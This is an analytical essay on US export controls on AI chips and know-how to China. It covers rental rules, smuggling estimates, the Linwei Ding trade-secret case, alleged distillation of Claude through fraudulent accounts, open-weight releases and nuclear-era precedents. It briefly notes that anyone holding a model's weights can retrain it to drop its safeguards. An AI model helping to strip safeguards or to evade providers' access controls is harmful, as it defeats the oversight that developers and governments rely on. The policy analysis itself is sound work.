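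A Chinese company can rent time on restricted chips in Malaysia or Japan, send its data over the internet and get back a trained model. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed this as long as the customer was not under sanctions and did not use the chips for a forbidden purpose. Most renting was therefore not smuggling, but it gave excluded buyers much of what the controls were meant to deny them.

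Under the new rule, a data centre needs a licence if it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or around 95 ordinary eight-chip servers. That is enough for a university or a small company, but far too little to train a leading model.

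Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also applies to data centres that start renting to Chinese companies after buying their chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing its chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster, a law firm whose clients include companies affected by such rules, calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

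A Chinese company could still get round the rule by renting through a front company. The exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, though BIS expects it to investigate who owns its customers. The exception for recommender systems may also be hard to police, since the same chips can train other kinds of model.

Renting chips to Chinese customers gives the United States more leverage than selling them, because a government can order a data centre in a friendly country to cut off a customer but cannot get a chip back from China. A ban on large rentals gives up some of that leverage and may push some customers towards smuggled chips. The ban still seems justified if the aim is to limit how much computing power Chinese developers can use, because a model trained on rented chips is just as useful as one trained on chips the developer owns.

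### Huawei as a supplier

Huawei is the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia. The American controls limit its sales indirectly, by restricting the machines and foreign factories it could use to make better chips. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced equipment from the United States and its allies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, this has limited SMIC to a 7-nanometre production process, several generations behind the best.

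The Council's article tests the claim that Huawei could make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. Under what it calls very aggressive assumptions, Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Its output would still equal about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster and improving its chips.

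The comparison is a little unfair to Huawei, which does not need to supply the whole world, but Nvidia was also ahead within China in 2024. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that year, while about a million Nvidia chips entered China legally. Most of the Nvidia chips were weakened versions, but Chinese companies still wanted them.

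Chinese chip designers could also have their chips made in more advanced factories abroad. BIS already required those factories to presume that an advanced chip was restricted unless the designer could show otherwise. The November rule gives designers in certain countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. If these rules hold, over the next few years Huawei will probably remain a useful second source of AI chips for China but not a replacement for Nvidia.

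### How many chips got through?

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. Chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, according to its 90 per cent interval, with a median estimate of 660,000. These figures exclude rented computing.

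Epoch reached this figure in two ways. One was to count known cases from indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. It ran many simulations, drawing each uncertain number at random from a plausible range, and the median result was about 530,000.

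The other method started from the black market inside China, where selling restricted chips is not illegal. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which could range from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who imported chips without a dealer. This gave a median estimate of about 700,000. Epoch combined the estimates from the two methods, giving more weight to the first.

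The result depends heavily on Epoch's guess that reporters and investigators have found about a quarter of all diverted chips, a figure based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. This makes the estimated total four times the known cases, but if only one in ten had been found, it would be ten times. Epoch gives two different ranges for the detection rate, 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

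Two cases also dominate the count. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, for about 111,000. The Megaspeed figure comes from a gap in the records. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. Epoch allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

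Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. Its researchers had found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though they called the data patchy. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that work to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch's second method also draws on the CNAS work. An error in the CNAS figures could therefore affect all three estimates.

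Trade statistics provide a partly separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A gap of about $3.2 billion would be expected if smugglers hid the destination from Malaysian customs, but it could also arise if the two countries classify goods or record their origin differently. The gap therefore supports the view that smuggling was large but doesn't confirm any particular total.

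Finding out who uses the chips is even harder. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot do so without a scheme that makes suppliers identify their customers.

### What were the smuggled chips worth in time?

By Epoch's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 smuggled ones gives nearly 1.9 million, of which the smuggled chips are roughly a third. Without them, China's stock would have been a third smaller and would have had to grow by half to get back to the same level. The delay depends on how fast the stock grows:

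delay in months = 12 × ln(1.5) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The Council on Foreign Relations projects that Huawei's output will rise two and a half times between 2025 and 2026 but fall from 5 to 4 per cent of Nvidia's, which implies that Nvidia's output will roughly triple. If China's stock of chips also tripled each year, the smuggled chips would equal a little over four months of growth. The stock has probably grown more slowly because of the controls. If it only doubled each year, they would equal seven months. The range is two to four months with Epoch's low estimate and nine to fifteen with its high one.

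This calculation assumes that growth is steady, that all the smuggled chips are in use, and that Chinese companies would not have replaced them. The last assumption is the weakest, because without smuggled chips the companies would presumably have bought more from Huawei or rented more abroad, so the true delay was probably shorter. The calculation also measures computing power, not the quality of the models, and a developer with fewer chips may find ways to use them better.

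### Do the controls still cost China anything?

The argument that the controls are failing rests mainly on the volume of smuggled chips. Epoch's central estimates imply that smuggled computing power tripled, from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. At the top of Epoch's range, more than half of China's AI computing power was smuggled. The *Financial Times* found in 2025 that Nvidia's B200, then one of its best chips, was the most sought-after model on the Chinese black market and widely available there. A Chinese laboratory with enough money could probably get a few thousand good chips.

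The controls still make restricted chips expensive for excluded buyers. Epoch thinks black-market prices may be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one case it lists, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, a broker resold $180 million worth for $230 million, a much smaller mark-up. Buyers also go without a normal warranty or repairs from the manufacturer, which matters for machines that run constantly.

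Smuggled chips also make up only a small share of the world's AI computing power, about 3 per cent by Epoch's median estimate, similar to what a single American laboratory, xAI, had at the time. On the same figures, China's entire stock, including smuggled chips, was only about 9 per cent of the world's. American policy is not the only reason China's share is so small, since China chose to restrict imports of the H20. But Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them, which suggests that they would have bought many more and better chips if they could.

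The evidence therefore suggests that the controls do hinder China, though they have failed to keep advanced chips out of the country. The controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more than the controls on chips. If SMIC could buy the best machines, Chinese companies would have much less reason to pay smugglers.

The November rule could make smuggling harder or more common. Companies that lose their rented chips in February will want replacements, and some will be willing to pay black-market prices. Licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia will make the most familiar routes riskier, but brokers can set up a buyer elsewhere. The Flying Tiger servers passed through Taiwan and Japan, and neither is on the list of five.

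## How does AI know-how reach outsiders?

Chips are of little use to a company that doesn't know how to train a good model on them. That knowledge can leak too, through published research, private code and methods, model weights, a model's outputs, and experienced people. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Chinese companies are again the main excluded buyers, but they have also become major suppliers, because they publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download.

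| What leaks | How it moves | Cost of copying | Value to a buyer with few chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Papers and conferences | Almost nothing | Ideas, which take chips to test and use |
| Private code and methods | Employees who copy files; hacking | Almost nothing, once someone has access | Fewer wasted training runs |
| Model weights | Theft or open release | A file copy | A finished model |
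| A model's outputs | Customer accounts, some of them fraudulent | Fees for many answers, then some training | Part of the model's ability |
| Experienced people | New jobs and new companies | High salaries | Better judgement about what to try |

Model weights are worth the most to a buyer with few chips. Training a model with a trillion weights might take thousands of chips for months. Stored at one byte per weight, the trained model takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Thirteen H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold it, and two ordinary eight-chip servers could run it for a small group of users.

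Published research is the hardest of the five to control. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) notes that the neural networks behind today's models date from the 1960s to the 1980s. The three argue that AI has no distinct software or hardware that a government could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. Their argument seems right about the algorithms but overstated about hardware, since the United States has restricted the most powerful AI chips without stopping sales of ordinary computers.

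### The documents Linwei Ding took

Research papers leave out much of what a large laboratory knows about making thousands of chips work as one machine. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages on this subject to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its networking cards and the software that coordinates them. The department's list of stolen secrets does not include model weights.

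While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He pitched investors on an AI supercomputer that copied and adapted Google's designs. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

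On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). At an earlier hearing the judge had called it "too great a leap" to infer Ding's intentions in the spring from his contacts with Chinese state bodies the following November, according to Courthouse News. Chhabria let the theft convictions stand, although he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

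The defence asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

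In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up investment firm. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that a 2023 law requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets. The government therefore did not need to show the link to the Chinese state that it had failed to prove in court. No court has convicted the five entities of anything in this case.

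Ding's case shows that an insider could copy private methods out of a leading company for almost a year, but it is much weaker evidence that the methods reached anyone who could use them. Khan also left his employer with copied designs, but he had a government ready to build from them, whereas Ding had a new company looking for investors. A buyer would also have needed thousands of chips to make much use of instructions for connecting them.

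### People who change employers

An engineer can take knowledge to a new job without copying any files. Much of a laboratory's computing power goes to experiments, and someone who remembers which ones failed can save a new employer from repeating them. The employer can then need fewer chips as well as less time. Some of this knowledge is tacit, as it is in centrifuge work.

Most such moves are legal. California, where many of the leading American laboratories are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law protects a company's secrets but not the general skill its staff have built up. The Chinese government runs "talent plans" to encourage experts to come to China, and Ding applied to one in Shanghai in late 2023, writing that he planned to help China match the international level in computing infrastructure. There is no good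 public measure of how much know-how moves this way, because legal job changes leave no record of what people remembered.

### Has anyone stolen a leading model's weights?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. This is only modest reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and a company that did notice might not disclose the theft.

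The distillation campaigns described below are some indirect evidence that the accused companies had not stolen the weights of the models they were copying. A company with its own copy of Claude, Anthropic's model, could query it privately and would have little reason to use thousands of fake accounts.

A single theft of a model's weights could still matter a great deal. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare protecting weights to keeping other sensitive weapons information secret. They are concerned mainly with terrorists and small hostile states, which could not train a leading model themselves but might be able to run a stolen one. They admit that the difficult part is dealing with insiders and balancing security against productivity. Researchers need access to the weights to do their work, so protecting weights is harder than locking up a finished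 product.

### The accusations of distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about secretly distilling a competitor's model.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Resellers get round this private supplier control by opening large numbers of accounts under false identities, some with stolen payment cards. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot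 for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000, or 1 per cent.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, about nine times the February total for all three laboratories. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 800 per account. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, the operators moved to another.

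Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude and presenting the answers as the work of its Kimi models. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days. If this is true, Moonshot was reducing the load on its own chips as well as collecting training data, because Anthropic's computers were answering the requests.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency made similar charges against six Chinese companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies' claim that distillation was "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing only that the campaigns had taken place "likely with Chinese government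 awareness". Later that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

### The replies from China

The companies have said little. None of the three accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a Chinese newspaper's request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). None of the six named in September responded to reporters.

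Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's commerce ministry called the US allegations of distillation groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. China had accused American firms in July of doing the same to Chinese models, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

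The ministry is right that the technique is common, but this does not answer the charge that companies used false accounts to get access. The comparison with American firms is also imperfect, because an American developer can download a Chinese model whose weights are public and would not need a false account to learn from it.

Some independent researchers were also sceptical of the Trump administration's accusation in July that Moonshot had used Anthropic's technology to build its Kimi K3 model. They pointed to a lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

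It seems very likely that large distillation campaigns took place. Lawfare notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation in February. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude release. But outsiders cannot check the account records, and Anthropic sells competing models and advocates export controls. The agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data, so their advisory is not clearly independent support.

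### How much does distillation help?

The evidence that distillation explains most of the Chinese companies' progress is much weaker. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. That finding makes the accusation plausible, but it doesn't show how much any Chinese model gained. Many companies can buy answers from Claude, but very few have built a model close to the best. Those few also needed good engineers, a strong model of their own to start from and a lot of computing power.

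The agencies also objected to DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training costs, saying it left out data obtained through distillation. The objection is fair if the accusation is correct, though DeepSeek had already said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, expects distilled models to be fragile as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Blocking would deprive Chinese developers of new answers from American models, but their own models would keep the abilities they had already learned.

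Anthropic argues that distillation undermines chip controls but also strengthens the case for them, because a company needs advanced chips to distil on a large scale. Both claims can be true for a laboratory trying to match the best models. The second is less convincing for a small buyer, which could download an open model and train it further on answers from another company's model, using far fewer chips than it would need to train a model from scratch.

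A company with access to a strong model can also use it to do engineering work. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems and to research new model designs. A company that cannot hire experienced engineers may be able to get some of the same help from a model, and chip controls do not prevent this.

Suppliers cannot easily stop distillation, because a single question from a distiller looks much like one from an ordinary customer. They can look for repetitive traffic across many accounts, check customers' identities and warn each other, but a banned user can return through another reseller. Just Security argues that companies' own defences will not deter Chinese laboratories and that the government should act. The agencies suggested giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. This might spoil some of the training data, but The Next Web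 points out that wrongly suspected customers would also get worse answers without knowing why.

### Open weights as lawful supply

A company that publishes its model's weights gives outsiders more than distillation can, and it usually breaks no rule. No group of states coordinates limits on releasing weights. Even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, exempted published ones. Chinese developers that publish weights are outside suppliers, as China was before it joined the NPT, because they have made no promise to withhold them.

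There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. Users can run the model on their own machines without sending private data to the developer, adapt it to their work, and keep using it if the developer raises prices or cuts them off. Independent researchers can study it more closely than they can a closed model.

Khlaaf and colleagues add that withholding weights does little for security, because attackers can copy a model's behaviour from its answers, a method called distillation. The distillation campaigns of 2026 partly support this claim. But unlike downloading published weights, distillation takes money and effort, yields an incomplete copy, and gives the supplier a chance to notice.

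The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. A closed supplier can ban a dangerous customer or add a safeguard after discovering a problem, but someone who has the weights can keep the old version and train it to drop its safeguards. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections, and that publishing them would spread dangerous abilities beyond any government's control. Anthropic sells closed models and so benefits from this argument, but the argument is sound. Releasing a weak model carries little risk, but openness becomes harder to defend as models get better at tasks such as hacking.

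The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are now only months behind the best closed models on sale. The gap with the strongest American models is larger, because the leading laboratories have models they have not released to the public. The gap may be smaller for particular skills. According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic does not offer to the general public.

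American companies are among the users of Chinese model weights. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, said in 2025 that his company relied a lot on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap.

Banning Chinese models from sensitive government systems would be reasonable, because a hidden flaw there could do serious harm and would be hard to find. The risk is smaller for an ordinary company that runs such a model on its own servers, because its data does not have to go to China. Better American open models might win back some of these customers, but Chinese developers could download them too.

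## Which nuclear lessons hold for AI, and which do not?

Governments that want to limit exports of AI chips and models can draw six lessons from the nuclear record. Most hold for chips at least in part, but they are of little use once a model's weights are public. One reason to apply them cautiously is that the aims differ. Nuclear suppliers wanted to keep certain countries from getting any bomb at all, an aim that even a small leak could defeat. The American chip controls are mainly meant to keep China behind, and a small leak of chips reduces the United States' lead only slightly.

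### CoCom, a closer precedent

In this respect the chip controls look more like CoCom than like the NSG. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty, but its members met in Paris and agreed on lists of goods to restrict, including computers, machine tools and telecommunications equipment.

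In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) draw three lessons from CoCom: the list of controlled goods keeps growing, the target gets much of the technology anyway, and quarrels over enforcement damage alliances. They expect all three problems to be worse with China. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, but China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

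It is hard to say how well CoCom worked. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that they had contributed to an American lead in electronics of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 a decade later. These figures are difficult to reconcile, and the Pentagon had an interest in stricter controls. They suggest that CoCom probably delayed Soviet progress, and that nobody knew by how much.

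### How the two supplies differ

The best argument that AI chips are easier to control than centrifuges is that few firms can make the chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Other differences make chips easier to smuggle than centrifuges.

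| | Nuclear technology | AI | Effect on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | 6 to 59 for each dual-use item | One to three at many steps of chipmaking | Easier |
| Amount needed | About 25 kilograms of uranium for a simple bomb, by Khan's figure | Hundreds of thousands of chips for a leading supercomputer | Easier |
| Ageing | A 1970s centrifuge design still works | Chips fall behind within a few years | Easier against a rival |
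| Copying | Drawings copy easily, but the machines are hard to build | Weights copy completely and run on a few servers | Harder |
| Lawful trade | Small for enrichment plants, large for industrial parts | Very large | Harder |
| Shared norm | Most states have renounced the bomb by treaty | No equivalent promise | Harder |

Chipmaking may not stay this concentrated. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips of 14 nanometres or less in 2023, but warns that China is investing heavily to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking. The controls give China another reason to do so.

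The number of chips matters. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that all the advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 would fill only one or two of the best AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Belfield adds that a buyer can't solve the problem by stockpiling, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. This is true of a company trying to match the best models. It is much less true of a group that wants one particular dangerous ability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer chips, which makes the group's old chips more useful for that purpose over time. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, reply that the same improvements also help whoever has the most chips to build better models, which can be used for defence. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if defence is no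 harder than attack.

### One capable supplier outside the group

In the early 1970s, suppliers' fear of losing sales to France weakened nuclear export rules for everyone. CoCom had similar trouble with its own members. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer, refused Soviet requests for computer-controlled milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones in breach of CoCom rules. Toshiba and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, then sold the Soviets machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. France excused its sales partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well".

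The lesson holds for chips, but there are fewer suppliers. No firm outside the United States and its allies can replace Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC or ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The main risk is therefore that an ally drops out of the controls, which would do far more damage than losing one of several dozen pump makers. A former American official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed to limits only "under significant duress". Even a delay weakens the controls. Washington announced its controls before its partners announced theirs, and Chinese firms used the interval to stockpile chips and chipmaking machines.

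The lesson applies most strongly to AI models. Chinese developers already give away the weights of models that are only months behind the best ones American companies sell, so an American ban on exporting closed models would withhold a fairly small advantage.

### Unlisted parts

Pakistan built much of its enrichment plant from goods, such as inverters, that no export control list covered. Chinese companies have likewise bought AI hardware that U.S. controls did not cover. Until December 2024 the United States left high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, off its list, and Chinese firms bought it in huge quantities. They also linked large numbers of permitted chips. One expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno thought a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s, a weakened version of Nvidia's H100, to do the work of 1,000 H100s.

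Aarne and Petrie are more positive about control lists. They think the October 2023 US definition covered the right chips, so buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling. This is somewhat generous, because Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new limits. But the broader point is fair, since officials can define a chip by its performance, as Britain eventually defined inverters by frequency, without guessing what the buyer wants it for.

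Unlisted parts do matter, but CoCom's history shows that listing too many also causes problems. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that were on sale almost everywhere. Long lists annoy allies and give licensing officials more applications than they can check. A sensible test for listing a part is whether few firms make it and the buyer has no good substitute. High-bandwidth memory meets both conditions, unlike ordinary servers.

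### Ports and firms with weak law

This lesson needs the least adjustment, because chip brokers have allegedly used nominal buyers in third countries much as Khan's network used Dubai and Malaysia. Lind and Mastanduno cite an American study in which officials said that Chinese and Russian buyers could set up a shell company in days, while exposing one might take years. Chips are also small enough that the number a smuggler might carry by hand would fit in a shoebox.

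The large lawful trade makes the problem worse, because Malaysia and Singapore have real data centres that order thousands of servers. But a data centre is much harder to hide than a centrifuge plant. Ansari notes that large clusters of AI chips use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect. An inspector can therefore check whether a buyer has a building and a power supply to match its order. This check might have exposed the nominal buyer in the Super Micro case. It would not help once the chips were in China, where American inspectors cannot demand to see them.

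Security Council Resolution 1540 requires countries to control weapons-related exports. No equivalent exists for chips, so a country such as Taiwan need not punish breaches of the American chip export rules. Even if the Council passed one, it would be slow to work. The United Arab Emirates and Malaysia took years to pass the export laws that Resolution 1540 required, and today's chips would be out of date after a similar delay.

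### Tips, inspections and audits

Western intelligence services, not customs officers, found the centrifuge parts on the BBC China. Intelligence also mattered under CoCom, when the Pentagon's estimate of Soviet gains relied on papers from a former engineer in the KGB's technology directorate. Aarne and Petrie likewise propose that intelligence agencies look for secret data centres to back up formal inspections. They cite Israel's operation against Syria's reactor as a nuclear precedent, but it is an awkward one because Israel bombed the reactor instead of leaving it to inspectors.

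Tips will still matter for chips, but intelligence officers can't follow every server as they followed five containers. Random audits could do more of the work, because a large project needs so many chips. If *n* chips have disappeared from a register and an auditor checks a random share *p* of it, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Aarne and Petrie apply the same calculation to chips tampered with at the factory. An auditor who checks one chip in a thousand has a 63 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 1,000 chips, and a more than 99 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 5,000. But the auditor must be able to tell a real chip from a dummy carrying a real chip's label, and would learn of the loss only after it happened.

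### Equipment without skill

Libya left many of its centrifuge parts in their boxes. The Soviet Union used the technology it acquired, but badly. Lind and Mastanduno think its economy held it back more than CoCom's export controls did, because factory managers had production quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process. At one chemical plant, the managers made British suppliers expand the instruction "open valve A" to say that the operator should use both hands and turn it three times counterclockwise.

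Buyers' incompetence made up for the failure of nuclear controls in Libya and helped CoCom for decades, but the chip controls on China can't depend on it. Chinese companies learned to make solar panels and batteries so well that they now lead the world in both, and DeepSeek trained a strong model on fewer and weaker chips than its American rivals used.

Lind and Mastanduno go further and suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation. This is plausible for Huawei, which gains customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. It is less plausible for Chinese AI developers, who would be unlikely to pay black-market prices for chips if they were better off without them. For a small or inexperienced buyer, the nuclear lesson still applies to hardware, but much less to model weights, because running a finished model takes far less skill than training one.

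### The price of bringing outsiders in

The NSG admitted China while China still had contracts to supply Pakistan, and later exempted India from its main rule. CoCom granted exceptions to its own members, thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. One exception allowed an American company to sell the Soviets machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably improved Soviet missile guidance.

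The chip controls already have exceptions. The United States let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix send restricted technology to their own factories in China. In the summer of 2025 it allowed H20 sales again, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. Lind and Mastanduno see the waivers as necessary to keep the allies together, which seems right. The H20 decision is harder to defend on those grounds, because it treated a security control as something to trade.

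China would be hard to bring into an AI counterpart to the NSG. It already had nuclear weapons when it joined the NSG, so it gave up sales but none of its own capability. It would have no reason to join a group that existed to deny it chips. It might join one that kept dangerous AI away from terrorists, but it would almost certainly ask for looser controls on itself in return.

### Three plans for an AI supplier agreement

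Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" based on the export clause of the NPT. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency found to be following its safety rules. They would begin with a register of chips, which would require reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Later they would add random audits and hold owners responsible for missing chips. The agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips of all kinds, and its control list would be far narrower than CoCom's.

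Belfield mostly assumes that no outside supplier is important. The plan needs only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If another country became a "compute haven", renting chips to anyone and ignoring the safety rules, the members would stop selling to it. That threat would work until the haven could buy enough chips from Huawei. The members would then have to offer better terms than Huawei or bring China in, and Belfield thought an agency without China more likely. In 2024 Belfield described smuggling as relatively small, but later estimates contradict this.

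Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose treating advanced chips like enriched uranium in the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers would need licences that identified the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, check camera feeds and confirm that owners had destroyed the chips they reported as scrap. The paper also proposes chips that can lock themselves if they cross a border without authorisation.

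This plan has a better chance of winning over China because it does not ask China to accept a permanent disadvantage. Its proponents point out that the United States cooperated with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological arms out of self-interest. But China would have to control Huawei's exports and stop its developers from publishing the weights of any model that could help someone build such weapons. Washington would find it difficult to ask for this while refusing to sell China chips.

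In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose using chip registers, customer checks, hardware limits and production caps to make it possible to stop anyone from training a model above an agreed size. Under this plan, any chipmaker that refused to join would be an outside supplier, even if it sold only in its own country, so the plan depends most heavily on China's agreement. Aarne and Petrie's security hardware has the same problem, and they accept that it could not stop a country with its own chip factories from making chips without it.

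Lind and Mastanduno advise against any formal new CoCom. They think that it would force countries such as South Korea to choose between the United States and China, and that some might refuse to join. They also warn against punishing allies' companies for breaking American rules. When Washington tried this in 1982 over a Soviet gas pipeline, European governments told their firms to ignore the rules. These are strong reasons to avoid a treaty, but they apply less to a modest standing group. NSG members tell each other when they refuse a licence. Chip suppliers could do the same and announce new controls on the same day, which alone would have reduced the stockpiling.

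### Chips that report their location

Unlike a centrifuge part, an AI chip can be located fairly well by measuring how quickly it responds to a trusted computer. Ansari rates this method as feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such computers would cost less than $1 million over several years. If a chip were diverted from Europe to China, its response would arrive tens of milliseconds late even if the signal travelled at the speed of light. Belfield incorrectly gives the delay as a few microseconds, which would be much harder to detect.

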